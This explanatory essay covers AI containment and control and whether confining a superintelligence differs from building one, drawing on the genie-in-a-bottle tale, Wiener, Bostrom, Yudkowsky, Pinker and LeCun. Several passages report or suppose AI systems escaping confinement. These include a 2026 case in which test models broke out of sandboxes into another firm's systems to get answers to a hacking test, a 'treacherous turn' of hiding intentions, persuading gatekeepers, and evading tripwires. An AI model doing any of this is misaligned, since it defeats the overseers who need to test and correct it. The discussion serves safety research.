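# Is containing a very capable AI a different problem from building one? The question and the genie-in-a-bottle analogy

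## What the question asks

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever its aims. Engineers contain a system by cutting its network connections, running it on isolated hardware, restricting its permissions and having people decide what goes in and out. Together these barriers make up the system's box. Much of the writing on containment concerns a future superintelligence, a system that far outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual field. The question is whether people would also be able to confine such a system if they become able to build one, or whether confinement is a separate problem, perhaps harder and perhaps unsolvable.

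A milder form of the problem already exists. AI companies test new models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments where a model can act without affecting the outside world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got past such controls and broke into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. OpenAI could train these models but did not reliably contain them during testing. None of them was a superintelligence, so the case doesn't show what would happen with a far more capable system. It also matters whether a company in this position doesn't know how to contain its models or has failed to apply what it knows.

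### Containment, control and alignment

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Its definition requires a container to stop the system from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation and to keep the developers' observations of the system accurate. If a system under test can alter its own logs, its developers may believe that the container is working when it is not. The paper also argues that developers cannot count on being able to cut the power, because a system that understands its situation may find ways to avoid a shutdown.

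Control is the ability to direct, correct or stop a system, and containment is one means to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement by AI researchers from many countries, takes the term "control" from engineering. There it means regulating a running system, often by monitoring it and intervening, so that it keeps producing the desired outcome despite disturbances. Alignment means making a system's own aims fit what people want, so that it would behave well even if nothing confined it.

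A self-driving car illustrates the difference between containment, control and alignment. A developer who runs the car on a fenced track has contained it, because it cannot reach a public road even if it drives badly. A developer who gives the passenger a working brake has some control over the car, with or without a fence. The car is aligned if it aims to take its passengers where they want to go without hurting anyone, and it would then drive safely without a fence or anyone ready to brake. The fence can hold even if the brake fails, and if both work, a car that drives badly can do little harm.

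Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developers' intentions is sufficient for control but not necessary. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and a misaligned one may still be under control if the safety measures around it are strong enough. Much of the argument about containment depends on a caution they add in a footnote. The strength needed varies with the system's capability, and researchers dispute whether any measures can suffice for a highly capable one.

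Control also comes in degrees. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" Under the most literal control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. With some common sense, it pulls over at the first safe place. With a model of what the passenger probably wants, it continues to the next rest stop, assuming the passenger needs a restroom. If people have fully delegated the decision, the car stops at a gym without being asked, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout. The further the car moves from literal obedience, the less control the passenger has. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both control and safety. Most passengers would be satisfied with the car that pulls over, but Yampolskiy holds that partial safety is worth nothing when human extinction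 is at stake.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the literature on "loss of control" never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control always belongs to someone, so a developer may control a model that its users cannot. Control also exists at different levels, so a company can lose control of one test while keeping control of its network. The definition separates control over an AI system from control over the things people care about, such as the food supply, which AI could disrupt without any system taking charge of it.

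The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, uses "loss of control" more narrowly, only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By that standard, an escape that engineers detect and reverse within days is a failure of containment but not a loss of control.

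### Three senses of "possible"

Someone who says that people cannot contain a superintelligence may mean that logic or physics rules it out, that nobody could do it with known engineering, or that the people who build such systems will probably not do it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made similar distinctions about the related problem of building an AI that is friendly to people. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky argues that calling the problem theoretically impossible is a claim about every mind that anyone could ever design, which one counterexample would refute. The problem might still be beyond human ability, but Yudkowsky thought it more likely that a solution exists and that nobody will get around to finding it in time. With 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure, he would have felt "very relaxed" about the outcome. He also noticed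 that people use "impossible" both for a mathematical proof from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that."

The technical work shows a gap between what is logically possible and what engineers can do. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no available software met all the requirements for an AGI container, but they believed engineers could build one from existing techniques and a few new components. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes the reliable containment of highly capable systems as a subject of ongoing research. It adds that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software has a given property, cannot yet give strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave.

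Timing depends as much on competition and the burden of containment as on knowledge. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought the strictest available measures were too burdensome for competing projects to adopt, so they looked for easier ones.

A fair comparison between building and containing a superintelligence has to use the same sense of "possible" for both. Nobody has built one yet, although no known law of physics forbids it. If containment is impossible only in the sense that no engineer has managed it, then the two problems are in about the same position, and engineers may yet solve both. If a proof ruled out containment but not construction, the difference would be much deeper. Both problems could also be solvable, with companies racing to solve one while neglecting the other. The companies' incentives would then explain the gap, and laws or agreements might close it.

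### The usefulness condition

Any machine is easy to contain if nobody needs anything from it, because people can leave it switched off or let no one read its output. The question therefore needs the condition that people still get a substantial part of the benefit they built the system for while it stays confined. Yampolskiy includes this condition in his definition of the control problem, which asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence." *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) notes that the most secure method could make the AI useless, which would remove the reason for building it.

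Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they hinder a system's development and use. A light measure, such as an off button within easy reach, takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library. A medium one noticeably slows the system or makes it harder to develop. A heavy one severely reduces its performance or usefulness. Their example of a heavy measure is limiting the system to answering a small number of multiple-choice questions, which would keep it from persuading people to release it but would also make it hard to use or study. They expected light measures to be enough for the research of 2016, but not for any system that had shown it could improve itself.

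Usefulness matters for safety too, because a confined system may have unconfined rivals. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), says that boxing and similar methods seem to stall a superintelligence without letting anyone safely use its full abilities. A less careful developer could then build an unconstrained system that overtakes the confined one. The post compares such methods to slowing down AI research, which gives people time to find a better solution, though it acknowledges that this view may be too pessimistic. How much usefulness is enough is a matter of judgement. A system that only checks mathematical proofs could be valuable under restrictions that would cripple one meant to run a company.

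### Limiting capability and shaping motives

Bostrom's book treats the control problem as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem. Someone who hires an agent to find a house cannot see how many houses the agent visited and cannot assume that the agent cares about the result. The makers of a superintelligence would be in the same position, but with an agent far cleverer than they are. In Bostrom's classification of control methods, which is the usual one, they could try to limit what it can do (capability control) or shape what it wants (motivation selection). According to a commentary on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), either would have to be in place early, because people may have no power to constrain the system once it is superintelligent.

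Boxing is one of four forms of capability control. Physical boxing restricts the hardware through which the system could act. Informational boxing restricts what passes in and out, at the extreme to typed questions and yes-or-no answers. Bostrom thought physical barriers might have gaps their builders had not imagined and might give them a false sense of security. Informational barriers depend on a human gatekeeper, who can be manipulated.

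Incentive methods place the system in an environment where cooperating serves its goals. In one of Bostrom's proposals, the system's final goal is to collect reward tokens, which are secret number sequences. Its makers hand them over one at a time and destroy them if the system tries to seize them. Each token gives the system 99% of the satisfaction still open to it, so tokens in the distant future count for almost nothing. Suppose that defying its makers always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and that cooperating carries a risk below 1%. A system that maximises its expected satisfaction will then cooperate. The scheme relies on the system's confidence that people will keep handing over the tokens. A system that doubted this might take its own precautions against human error or a change of regime, and those precautions could be dangerous.

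Stunting means giving the system slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. The limits must be loose enough that the system is still intelligent, but tight enough that it can't overcome them. A very capable system may also infer a great deal about the rest of the world from data that looks narrow. Tripwires shut the project down if they detect an attempt to breach the box, an unexpected ability in a test, or a suspicious change in the system's internal processing. Bostrom considered tripwires useful during development, but an advanced system might evade them, and developers might lose patience with repeated shutdowns.

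Alfonseca and colleagues also list four methods for shaping motives. Direct specification writes ethical principles into the program, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Domesticity teaches the system to behave within set constraints. Indirect normativity gives the system a procedure for selecting better moral rules instead of a fixed list. Augmentation starts with something already benign, such as a human brain, and adds machine intelligence to it. Such methods can go wrong if the goal is badly chosen. For example, a system told to maximise happiness might destroy all life on earth and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

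In this classification, boxing is containment and motivation selection corresponds to alignment. The two classes are not fully separate. According to the IEET commentary, incentive methods seem to overlap with motivation selection. The token scheme supports this, since it works only on a system whose goals already include getting tokens.

### Four answers

People who have thought about whether containment is a separate problem have given, or could give, four answers.

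- The ability to build and the ability to contain come together. Whoever makes a system decides how it works and what it connects to, and can use the same knowledge to confine it. A writer named Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues along these lines about alignment. Designers are free to set an artificial agent's internal structure, its goals and its dealings with the outside world, a freedom that no company has over its employees.
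- Containment is harder than construction but feasible up to some level of capability. Babcock and colleagues propose several overlapping layers of defence, so that one flaw does not open the box, and think that such a system could go a considerable way towards solving the problem in practice.
- Lasting containment needs alignment first. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats the box as a place to develop and test systems with sturdier safety properties, and denies that it is a long-term solution. Yampolskiy likewise reports general agreement that limits on capability are at best temporary.
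- Containment of a superintelligence is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment runs into limits of computation itself. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, make a weaker claim on different grounds: a box is unlikely to hold an AGI in the long term, because the system might persuade someone to let it out.

Some of these answers are compatible. Containment could be feasible for systems somewhat beyond human ability and impossible for a superintelligence. A researcher who thinks alignment must come first can still want a good box for the years of testing before alignment is ready. But if lasting containment depends on alignment, a permanent box would be of little use, since a system with the right aims would behave well outside it.

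### Two uses of the genie

People often compare AI to a genie that nobody can put back in the bottle. The comparison covers two different worries. One is that a powerful being with aims of its own will try to escape confinement and may succeed. The other is that nobody can recall a technology once it is released, even if it has no aims. An ordinary computer program doesn't try to escape, but once it is published, people can copy it faster than anyone could collect the copies.

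The worry about release already applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace because people can copy and modify them and use them outside controlled environments. Yampolskiy reproduces a similar argument about the "global" control problem, the task of keeping every advanced AI under human control and not just one. Even if a developer built a system and proved it safe, someone else could strip the safeguards from a copy and spread it too widely to recall, or could independently build and release an equally capable system without safeguards. Containing one system well would therefore not protect the world from systems that other people release without containment, though the argument gives no reason to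 think that either system would escape a well-made box.

The two problems need different remedies. Stronger barriers and closer monitoring address confinement, while the problem of release requires protecting the model's parameters and agreement among everyone able to build or copy such a system. The problems overlap when a confined system copies itself to machines its makers do not control, because the failure of confinement is then also a release that they may be unable to undo.

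## The genie in the bottle: the story and what has been drawn from it

The comparison goes back to a tale in the *Arabian Nights*, a collection of Middle Eastern stories. "Genie" is an English form of the Arabic *jinni*, a kind of spirit. In Burton's translation, *The Book of The Thousand Nights And A Night*, a poor fisherman nets a copper jar whose lead cap bears the seal of King Solomon. He expects to sell the jar for ten gold coins, but he wants to know what is in it, so he works the cap loose with a knife. Smoke pours out and thickens into a giant jinni, which begs Solomon not to kill it. When the fisherman explains that Solomon died 1,800 years ago, the jinni says it will kill him.

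The jinni had rebelled against Solomon. The king's minister captured it, and when it refused to accept the faith and obey, Solomon shut it in the jar, stamped the lead with the name of God, and had other jinn throw the jar into the sea. For the first hundred years the jinni promised to make whoever freed it rich for ever. Later it promised the treasures of the earth, and after 400 years it promised three wishes. Nobody came, and in its rage it swore to kill its rescuer and leave him only the choice of how to die.

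Pleading fails, so the fisherman tries a trick. He asks the jinni, in the name engraved on Solomon's seal, to tell him truthfully how it fit into a jar too small for its hand. He says he won't believe it until he sees it. The jinni turns back into smoke and enters the jar, and the fisherman claps the cap on. In a footnote, Burton says he thinks the jinni goes back in because the fisherman has invoked the Most Great Name, not because it is stupid.

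Many retellings stop there. In Burton's translation, the fisherman threatens to throw the jar back and warn everyone who fishes nearby. The jinni pleads with him and swears by God to do him no harm and to make him prosperous, so he lets it out again. It immediately kicks the jar into the sea, and the fisherman wets himself in fear. But the jinni keeps its word. It leads him to a lake of coloured fish, and the Sultan gives him 400 gold coins for his catch. Once the jinni is free and the jar is gone, the fisherman's safety depends entirely on the jinni's oath.

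The fisherman made neither the jinni nor the jar, and he traps the jinni with a cap that Solomon had already stamped. In Edward Lane's translation, which appears in Georgia Tech's *The Story of the Fisherman*, the jinni tries to get out and the impression of the seal holds it back. Solomon could seal the jinni in because he was stronger and commanded other jinn. His seal held for 1,800 years, until the fisherman, who didn't know what was inside, opened the jar from the outside.

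### Wiener's warnings

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, applied the image of the genie to learning machines as early as 1949. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the editor of The New York Times asked him for an essay on what the "ultimate machine age" would be like, then rejected his first draft and requested another. The newspaper didn't publish the essay at the time, and *The Machine Age* (1949) stayed in an archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for some six decades. In an extract that VICE reprinted, Wiener writes that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance. "The genie in the bottle will not willingly go back in the bottle," he adds, and people have no reason to expect it to be well disposed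 to them. He asks for humility and awe and doesn't propose a better way to contain the machines.

Wiener returned to the tale in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In a revised edition, he writes that one of the simple truths children learn from stories is that a djinnee found in a bottle "had better be left there". He also uses the tale to distinguish two kinds of decision-making machine. A Monkey's Paw machine cannot learn, so it follows its instructions literally. It is named after "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes on a magic paw for money and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. A Bottled Djinnee machine bases its decisions on what it has learned, and nothing obliges it to decide as people would have. People can guard against a Monkey's Paw machine by examining its rules in advance, but this is harder with a Bottled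 Djinnee machine because what it learns later can change what it does.

Wiener later blurred this distinction. His *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) groups the fisherman's tale with "The Monkey's Paw" and "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it, and presents all three as stories about magic that carries out requests literally. The fisherman's tale doesn't belong in that group, because the fisherman never gives the jinni an order that it could misread. The jinni means to kill him because of a vow it made on its own.

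The article's practical argument doesn't depend on the tale. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It bankrupts its owner by piling up unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener argues that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

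Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) retells the tale with a different ending. The fisherman plays on the jinni's vanity, throws the jar back into the sea and lives happily ever after, without a second release or a bargain. Wiener now also expects learning machines to be as literal-minded as the monkey's paw. A machine that learns to win a war game will pursue victory as its programmers defined it, even if its own side is wiped out, unless they included survival in the definition.

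His remedy in that book is to make sure people can still intervene. He would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric sensors unless it had a handle for taking over when it headed for a tree. He also discusses failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a broken pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought they were legitimate against a danger people understand but of very little value against one nobody has recognised. Bostrom has the same kind of worry about unforeseen gaps in a physical box.

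### Disney's obedient genie

The Walt Disney company drew the opposite moral from the same story in a television programme. D23's *Our Friend the Atom (television)*, an entry in Disney's online encyclopedia, records that it aired on January 23, 1957. The host, the physicist Heinz Haber, presented the atom as a possible source of power and stressed the need for strict controls. In Genealogies of Modernity's *Science, Magic, and the Atom in Tomorrowland*, the historian of science Christopher Fite describes a giant genie that rises from the mushroom cloud of a nuclear test and looks down on the world with folded arms. A few minutes later it appears above a drawing of a nuclear reactor and bows to the audience.

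In the film, the fisherman tricks the genie back into its vessel and frees it only in return for three wishes. Haber explains that scientists have found their own genie locked up in uranium and can make it serve them. This ending is closer to Burton's text than Wiener's ending is, since Burton's jinni also wins its freedom by promising to help. But Burton's fisherman follows the jinni in terror, hoping it will keep its promise, while Disney's has mastered his genie. The film also closes the vessel with a plain lead stopper instead of a magical seal bearing Solomon's authority.

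Fite objects that portraying the atom as having a mind shifts responsibility for nuclear energy from the American state to a particle. He also notes that Disney had darker stories to choose from, including "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which the studio had already adapted for *Fantasia* (1940). Uranium has no aims, and controlling nuclear technology depends on what people do with it. A learning machine that pursues goals is more like the genie, but people can still shift responsibility onto it, and Wiener warned that responsibility for a decision will come back to anyone who does.

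### Badly worded wishes

Another group of stories is about magic that obeys. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his bread, wine and daughter do. Tithonus receives immortality without youth, so he grows ever more frail but cannot die. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, read such stories as warnings about the gap between a wish as stated and a wish as intended. Confinement plays no part in these stories, and it would not have helped Midas, who needed a better-worded wish. The fisherman has the reverse problem, since he has made no wish and the jinni wants to kill him.

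The best-known modern treatment of wishes is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which divides genies into three kinds. A person can safely tell the first kind, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." No wish is safe with the second. The third is not very powerful or intelligent, so its mistakes matter less.

Yudkowsky illustrates the unsafe kind of genie with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user assigns each outcome a reset probability. Each outcome's relative weight is its ordinary probability times the probability that no reset follows. If a fair coin toss has a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the weights are 0.5 × 0.01 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 for tails, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

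A user in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, uses the pump to try to save her. The user sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre, which satisfies the setting. If the user rules out explosions, she might fall from a window and break her neck. Each such rule excludes only one disaster. A human rescuer would not need these rules, because it would never occur to a rescuer to blow up the building. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a genie which shared all the user's values would not need a wish.

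The pump also has an emergency regret button as a safeguard. The pump assigns a reset probability of almost 1 to any future in which the user presses the button, which should steer it away from outcomes the user would hate. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button. The button goes unpressed whether the user is content or dead, so both futures avoid the near-certain reset. A real off switch could have the same problem if its designers treat a low number of presses as a sign of success.

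In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who took the essay to mean that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. His point was about how much information it takes to specify those values, and so how much people would have to get into the system's goals. The distinction matters for current language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and can explain why exploding the building is a bad way to rescue someone. They don't resemble a genie that cannot grasp what people mean, but understanding a person's intention doesn't guarantee acting on it.

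Yudkowsky has also come to think that stories about obedient genies mislead people about trained models. They imply that people can decide what an AI will want and merely choose badly. Training adjusts a model's parameters until its behaviour scores well, and Yudkowsky believes that nobody can use this process to give a superintelligence a particular preference that lasts as it grows smarter. If he is right, the stories are too hopeful, because nobody will be able to make a wish. Others answer that people can still learn from the stories to choose their wishes carefully, and that developers may yet learn to give very capable systems reliable orders. Only research on training can settle whether developers can do this.

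### The genie coefficient

*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, proposes measuring literal obedience in the AI agents that people already use. It defines the coefficient as the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. People never spell out a request completely. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't expect a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, and an agent with a bank account could make an odder mistake, such as buying a coffee plantation.

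They describe two forms of genie behaviour, which can occur together. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, takes the request literally and delivers something the user never intended. For example, it changes the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. A "golem" genie delivers what the user wanted but causes harm in the process. For example, it poses as millions of buyers to get one concert ticket and crowds out everyone else. Ordinary errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, don't count, and neither do cases in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving.

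Schneier and Raghavan propose judging an agent by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, which requires human judges. Their tests would offer the agent tempting shortcuts and include some tasks that nobody can complete honestly. They would weight each failure by the harm it would cause and score agents on their worst behaviour. Agents would also have to get the job done to score well, since otherwise they could succeed by refusing everything or asking endless questions. The same model would be run in several harnesses, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and controls how freely it may use them. Comparing the results could show which restrictions make a difference.

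So far this is a design, with no formula or scores. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) disputes the claim that such benchmarks are scarce, arguing that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge earlier tests of cheating and rule-breaking but think nothing yet ties them together. They want to run their tests in a safe, walled-off copy of a real system. Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on their essay, pointed out that OpenAI's models had just escaped from a testing environment of that kind. Measuring how far an agent will go therefore requires some ability to contain it.

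That escape also connects the problem of wishes with the problem of confinement. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, interpret the Hugging Face break-in as genie behaviour. On their account, the model was trying to get the highest possible score on a hacking test, and it broke out to steal the answers. They argue that a filter for bad instructions would not have helped, because the instructions were fine. If they are right, a system may leave its box simply because the easiest way to finish its task leads outside, even if it has no grudge or desire for freedom.

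### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom uses the word "genie" in another sense in *Superintelligence*, where he sorts possible systems by the work people give them. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command in the world, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals. None of these terms describes the system's own goals, so a genie in this sense might be loyal, literal-minded or hostile.

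Boxing suits an oracle best because an oracle only produces information, which people can restrict and inspect. A genie has to move things, build things or deal with people, and it could use any of these abilities to escape. Bostrom considers a genie that can build only inside a sealed space, perhaps behind a barrier rigged to explode if the genie breaks through. He doubts that anyone could be very confident in such a barrier against a superintelligence with versatile tools and building materials. He also asks what advantage this arrangement would have, even if the barrier held, over people building the object themselves from an oracle's blueprint.

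Waiting for orders may offer less protection than it appears to, because a genie given a large enough command could change a great deal before it next pauses. Bostrom suggests that a genie could show its user the likely results first and ask for confirmation, but a sovereign could be built to do the same.

The difference between an oracle and a genie is a matter of degree, as today's agents show. The same language model behaves much like an oracle in a chat window and much like a genie once the software around it gives it access to a browser, a command line and a company's passwords. Engineers can move it back towards the oracle by removing that access, but it can then no longer do the work that required it.

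### How well the comparison fits

Wiener defended the use of analogy in *God and Golem, Inc.* He thought it dangerous to assert an analogy on insufficient evidence and equally dangerous to reject one without proof that it doesn't matter. An analogy can show that a situation is coherent. The fisherman, for example, can open a container without being able to control what comes out. An analogy can also raise a useful question, such as who would seal up a system that outperforms everyone.

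The story cannot show how probable the outcome is, because storytellers choose their endings. Wiener and Disney gave the same tale opposite endings. Schneier and Raghavan observe that similar warnings appear in many cultures over thousands of years. This may be evidence about people who hold power, since storytellers had known kings and generals whose commands went wrong. It is much weaker evidence about learning machines, which none of the storytellers had seen.

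The analogy understates how useful a sealed AI could be. The jinni can only talk from inside the jar, and the fisherman gets his fish only after he releases the jinni. But much of what people want from a very capable AI is information, such as a proof or a drug design, which can pass through a barrier that stops everything else. Talk can still do harm, though. The sealed jinni begs, promises help and offers to tell a story if the fisherman lets it out first, and eventually he does.

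The jar also holds only one jinni, so the danger to the fisherman ends when the cap goes back on, whereas a trained model may have other copies running elsewhere. But copying also helps developers. Unlike the fisherman, they can run the same model thousands of times in invented situations and restore an earlier version that has no memory of those tests.

A trick that works once may not work again. Wiener's 1960 article describes draughts-playing programs that changed how they weighed their moves after studying past games, so tricks that would once have beaten them might no longer work. In Burton's tale, the jinni kicks the jar into the sea as soon as it gets out again, so the fisherman cannot repeat his trick. Developers could restore a copy of an AI that had never been exposed to a trick, but a later model might learn about the trick from published accounts.

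Solomon's counterpart is less clear. He had authority over the jinni, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable than any human guard. But a guard doesn't always have to be cleverer than the prisoner, and Solomon's seal kept working long after he died. In the tale, the seal already exists, while the makers of an AI would have to design one. Solomon also had obedient jinn to carry the jar away. Developers can similarly use AI models to watch other models, but this depends on the watchers being reliable.

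The largest difference between the tale and AI development is that developers make their system. Solomon had to capture a jinni that was already powerful and free, and the fisherman found it by accident. Developers can study their system and contain it while it is still weaker than they are. Nobody in the tale made the jinni, so the tale cannot show whether those advantages would be enough.

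## Whether the ability to build brings the ability to control

Several prominent writers think that people who can build a very capable AI will also be able to control it. One argument relies on the competence of engineers, another on the way technologies become safe over time, and a third on what a highly intelligent system would understand about its makers.

### Competence and testing

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, discusses stories in which an AI follows an instruction too literally. For example, it floods a town because it was told to keep the water behind a dam at a set level, or puts everyone on a dopamine drip because it was told to make people happy. Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that people would be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give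 it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the AI could work out how to rewire brains but would make elementary mistakes about what people mean.

He argues that designing a superintelligence takes exceptional engineering skill, and that engineers with that skill test a machine before they give it power. He also argues that interpreting words in context and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so a superintelligence would be good at both. He concludes that people able to build such a system would not give it dangerous power without testing it first, and that it would not misunderstand them.

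Pinker supports the second premise with the safety record of advanced societies. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. He expects developers to improve AI the same way, in small steps with constant adjustment.

The first two premises assume that skill is a single thing, but elsewhere in the essay Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to particular problems. He uses this to deny that an AI could be good at everything. By the same reasoning, a company could be excellent at training models and poor at confining them.

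Testing is also no safeguard if the system can escape from the test, as OpenAI's models did in 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's computers. The models did not take over a lab, but nobody meant to help them break in. In 2019, Pinker had written that no AI program had tried to take over the lab, and that a power-hungry system would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it.

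Another difficulty with the accident statistics is that engineers could learn from accidents only after they happened. This works when failures are common enough to study and small enough to survive.

### The jet engine comparison

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, relies on the same method. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he compares the fear that the first superintelligence will immediately escape to an imagined plan in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and fly it without a test, which he says nobody would be stupid enough to do. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. LeCun adds that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

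His argument assumes that AI will improve gradually, that developers will find and fix faults at each stage, and that the faults they miss will do limited harm. It also assumes that designers choose what a system pursues, since intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. If all this is true, people will know how to make a superintelligence safe by the time they can build one.

LeCun has defended each of these assumptions. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes his view that getting AI safety slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, "but will not wipe out humanity". He told TIME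 that orangutans are clever but have no desire to dominate anyone. He would hard-wire objectives into an AI so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails, and he thinks designing guardrails is somewhat like writing laws for people.

TIME added an editor's note to the interview, saying that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. LeCun accepts that making jets as reliable as they are now took a long time and that AI safety won't be easy either. But in his comparison, the ability to build jets came decades before the ability to make them this safe, with accidents in between that society could survive. This offers some hope that control of AI will follow construction, but it cannot show that the early failures of a superintelligence would be survivable, which his critics dispute.

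A capable AI, unlike a jet engine, might recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites Bostrom's name for this danger, the "treacherous turn", in which a system hides its abilities or intentions until people can no longer stop it. Gradual progress would give developers less warning if the system could conceal its faults.

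LeCun's opinion of current systems weakens his case further. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he agrees with many safety researchers that autoregressive models, which produce text one piece at a time, are uncontrollable. These include today's large language models, which he has thought too weak to be a threat. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but his stronger assurances are about a different kind of AI, with objectives built into it. Those assurances won't apply if companies reach superintelligence by improving language models.

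Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that Yann LeCun called the break-ins of 2026 "totally preventable". On his account, the agents did exactly what people had asked, the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may well be right that better engineering would have contained these models. But OpenAI was one of the best companies at building models, so his explanation is also evidence that skill at building doesn't bring skill at containment.

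### A system that understands its makers

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, develops the idea behind Pinker's third premise in more detail. The nanny of his title is an AI that people have programmed to be benevolent. It decides that the best way to maximise human happiness is to put everyone on a dopamine drip, whether they like it or not. Loosemore thinks the story is incoherent, for these reasons:

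1. An AI that nobody could stop would have to be extremely intelligent.
2. Such an AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its more abstract concepts are vague, its information may be out of date, and it has to cut some of its searches short.
3. If its programmers protest that a plan violates their intentions, that is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
4. An AI that knew all this and still treated its conclusion as beyond question would be contradicting itself.
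5. A sufficiently intelligent AI would notice the contradiction and remove it, so it would not go ahead with the plan.

Loosemore calls the assumption that an AI would ignore its own fallibility the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks other writers make this assumption because they imagine one particular design, in which the AI stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and calculates which outcome best satisfies the goals. Nobody has built such a system with general human-level ability. In the design he prefers, many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, so no single badly worded goal determines what the system does. He cites the world's roughly seven billion human beings as working examples of this design. He also predicts that a badly designed logical AI would rebuild itself this way.

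He denies attributing human morals to machines and says he asks only for logical consistency. Critics can accept that demand and still reject his third step, because a goal, unlike a belief, is neither true nor false. An AI can therefore doubt every fact it has learned without doubting its goal. Suppose its programmers meant to give it the goal of human flourishing but gave it the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. The AI can learn from their protest that they made a mistake, but this gives it a reason to stop only if its goals already include doing what they meant.

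Loosemore's defenders answer that nobody has to design an AI whose goals are separate from its knowledge. Developers could let the system's growing understanding correct its goals. But they would have to make sure it used the right part of that understanding while it was still too limited to work out what they meant, so they couldn't rely on a finished superintelligence to tell them how to program its first version.

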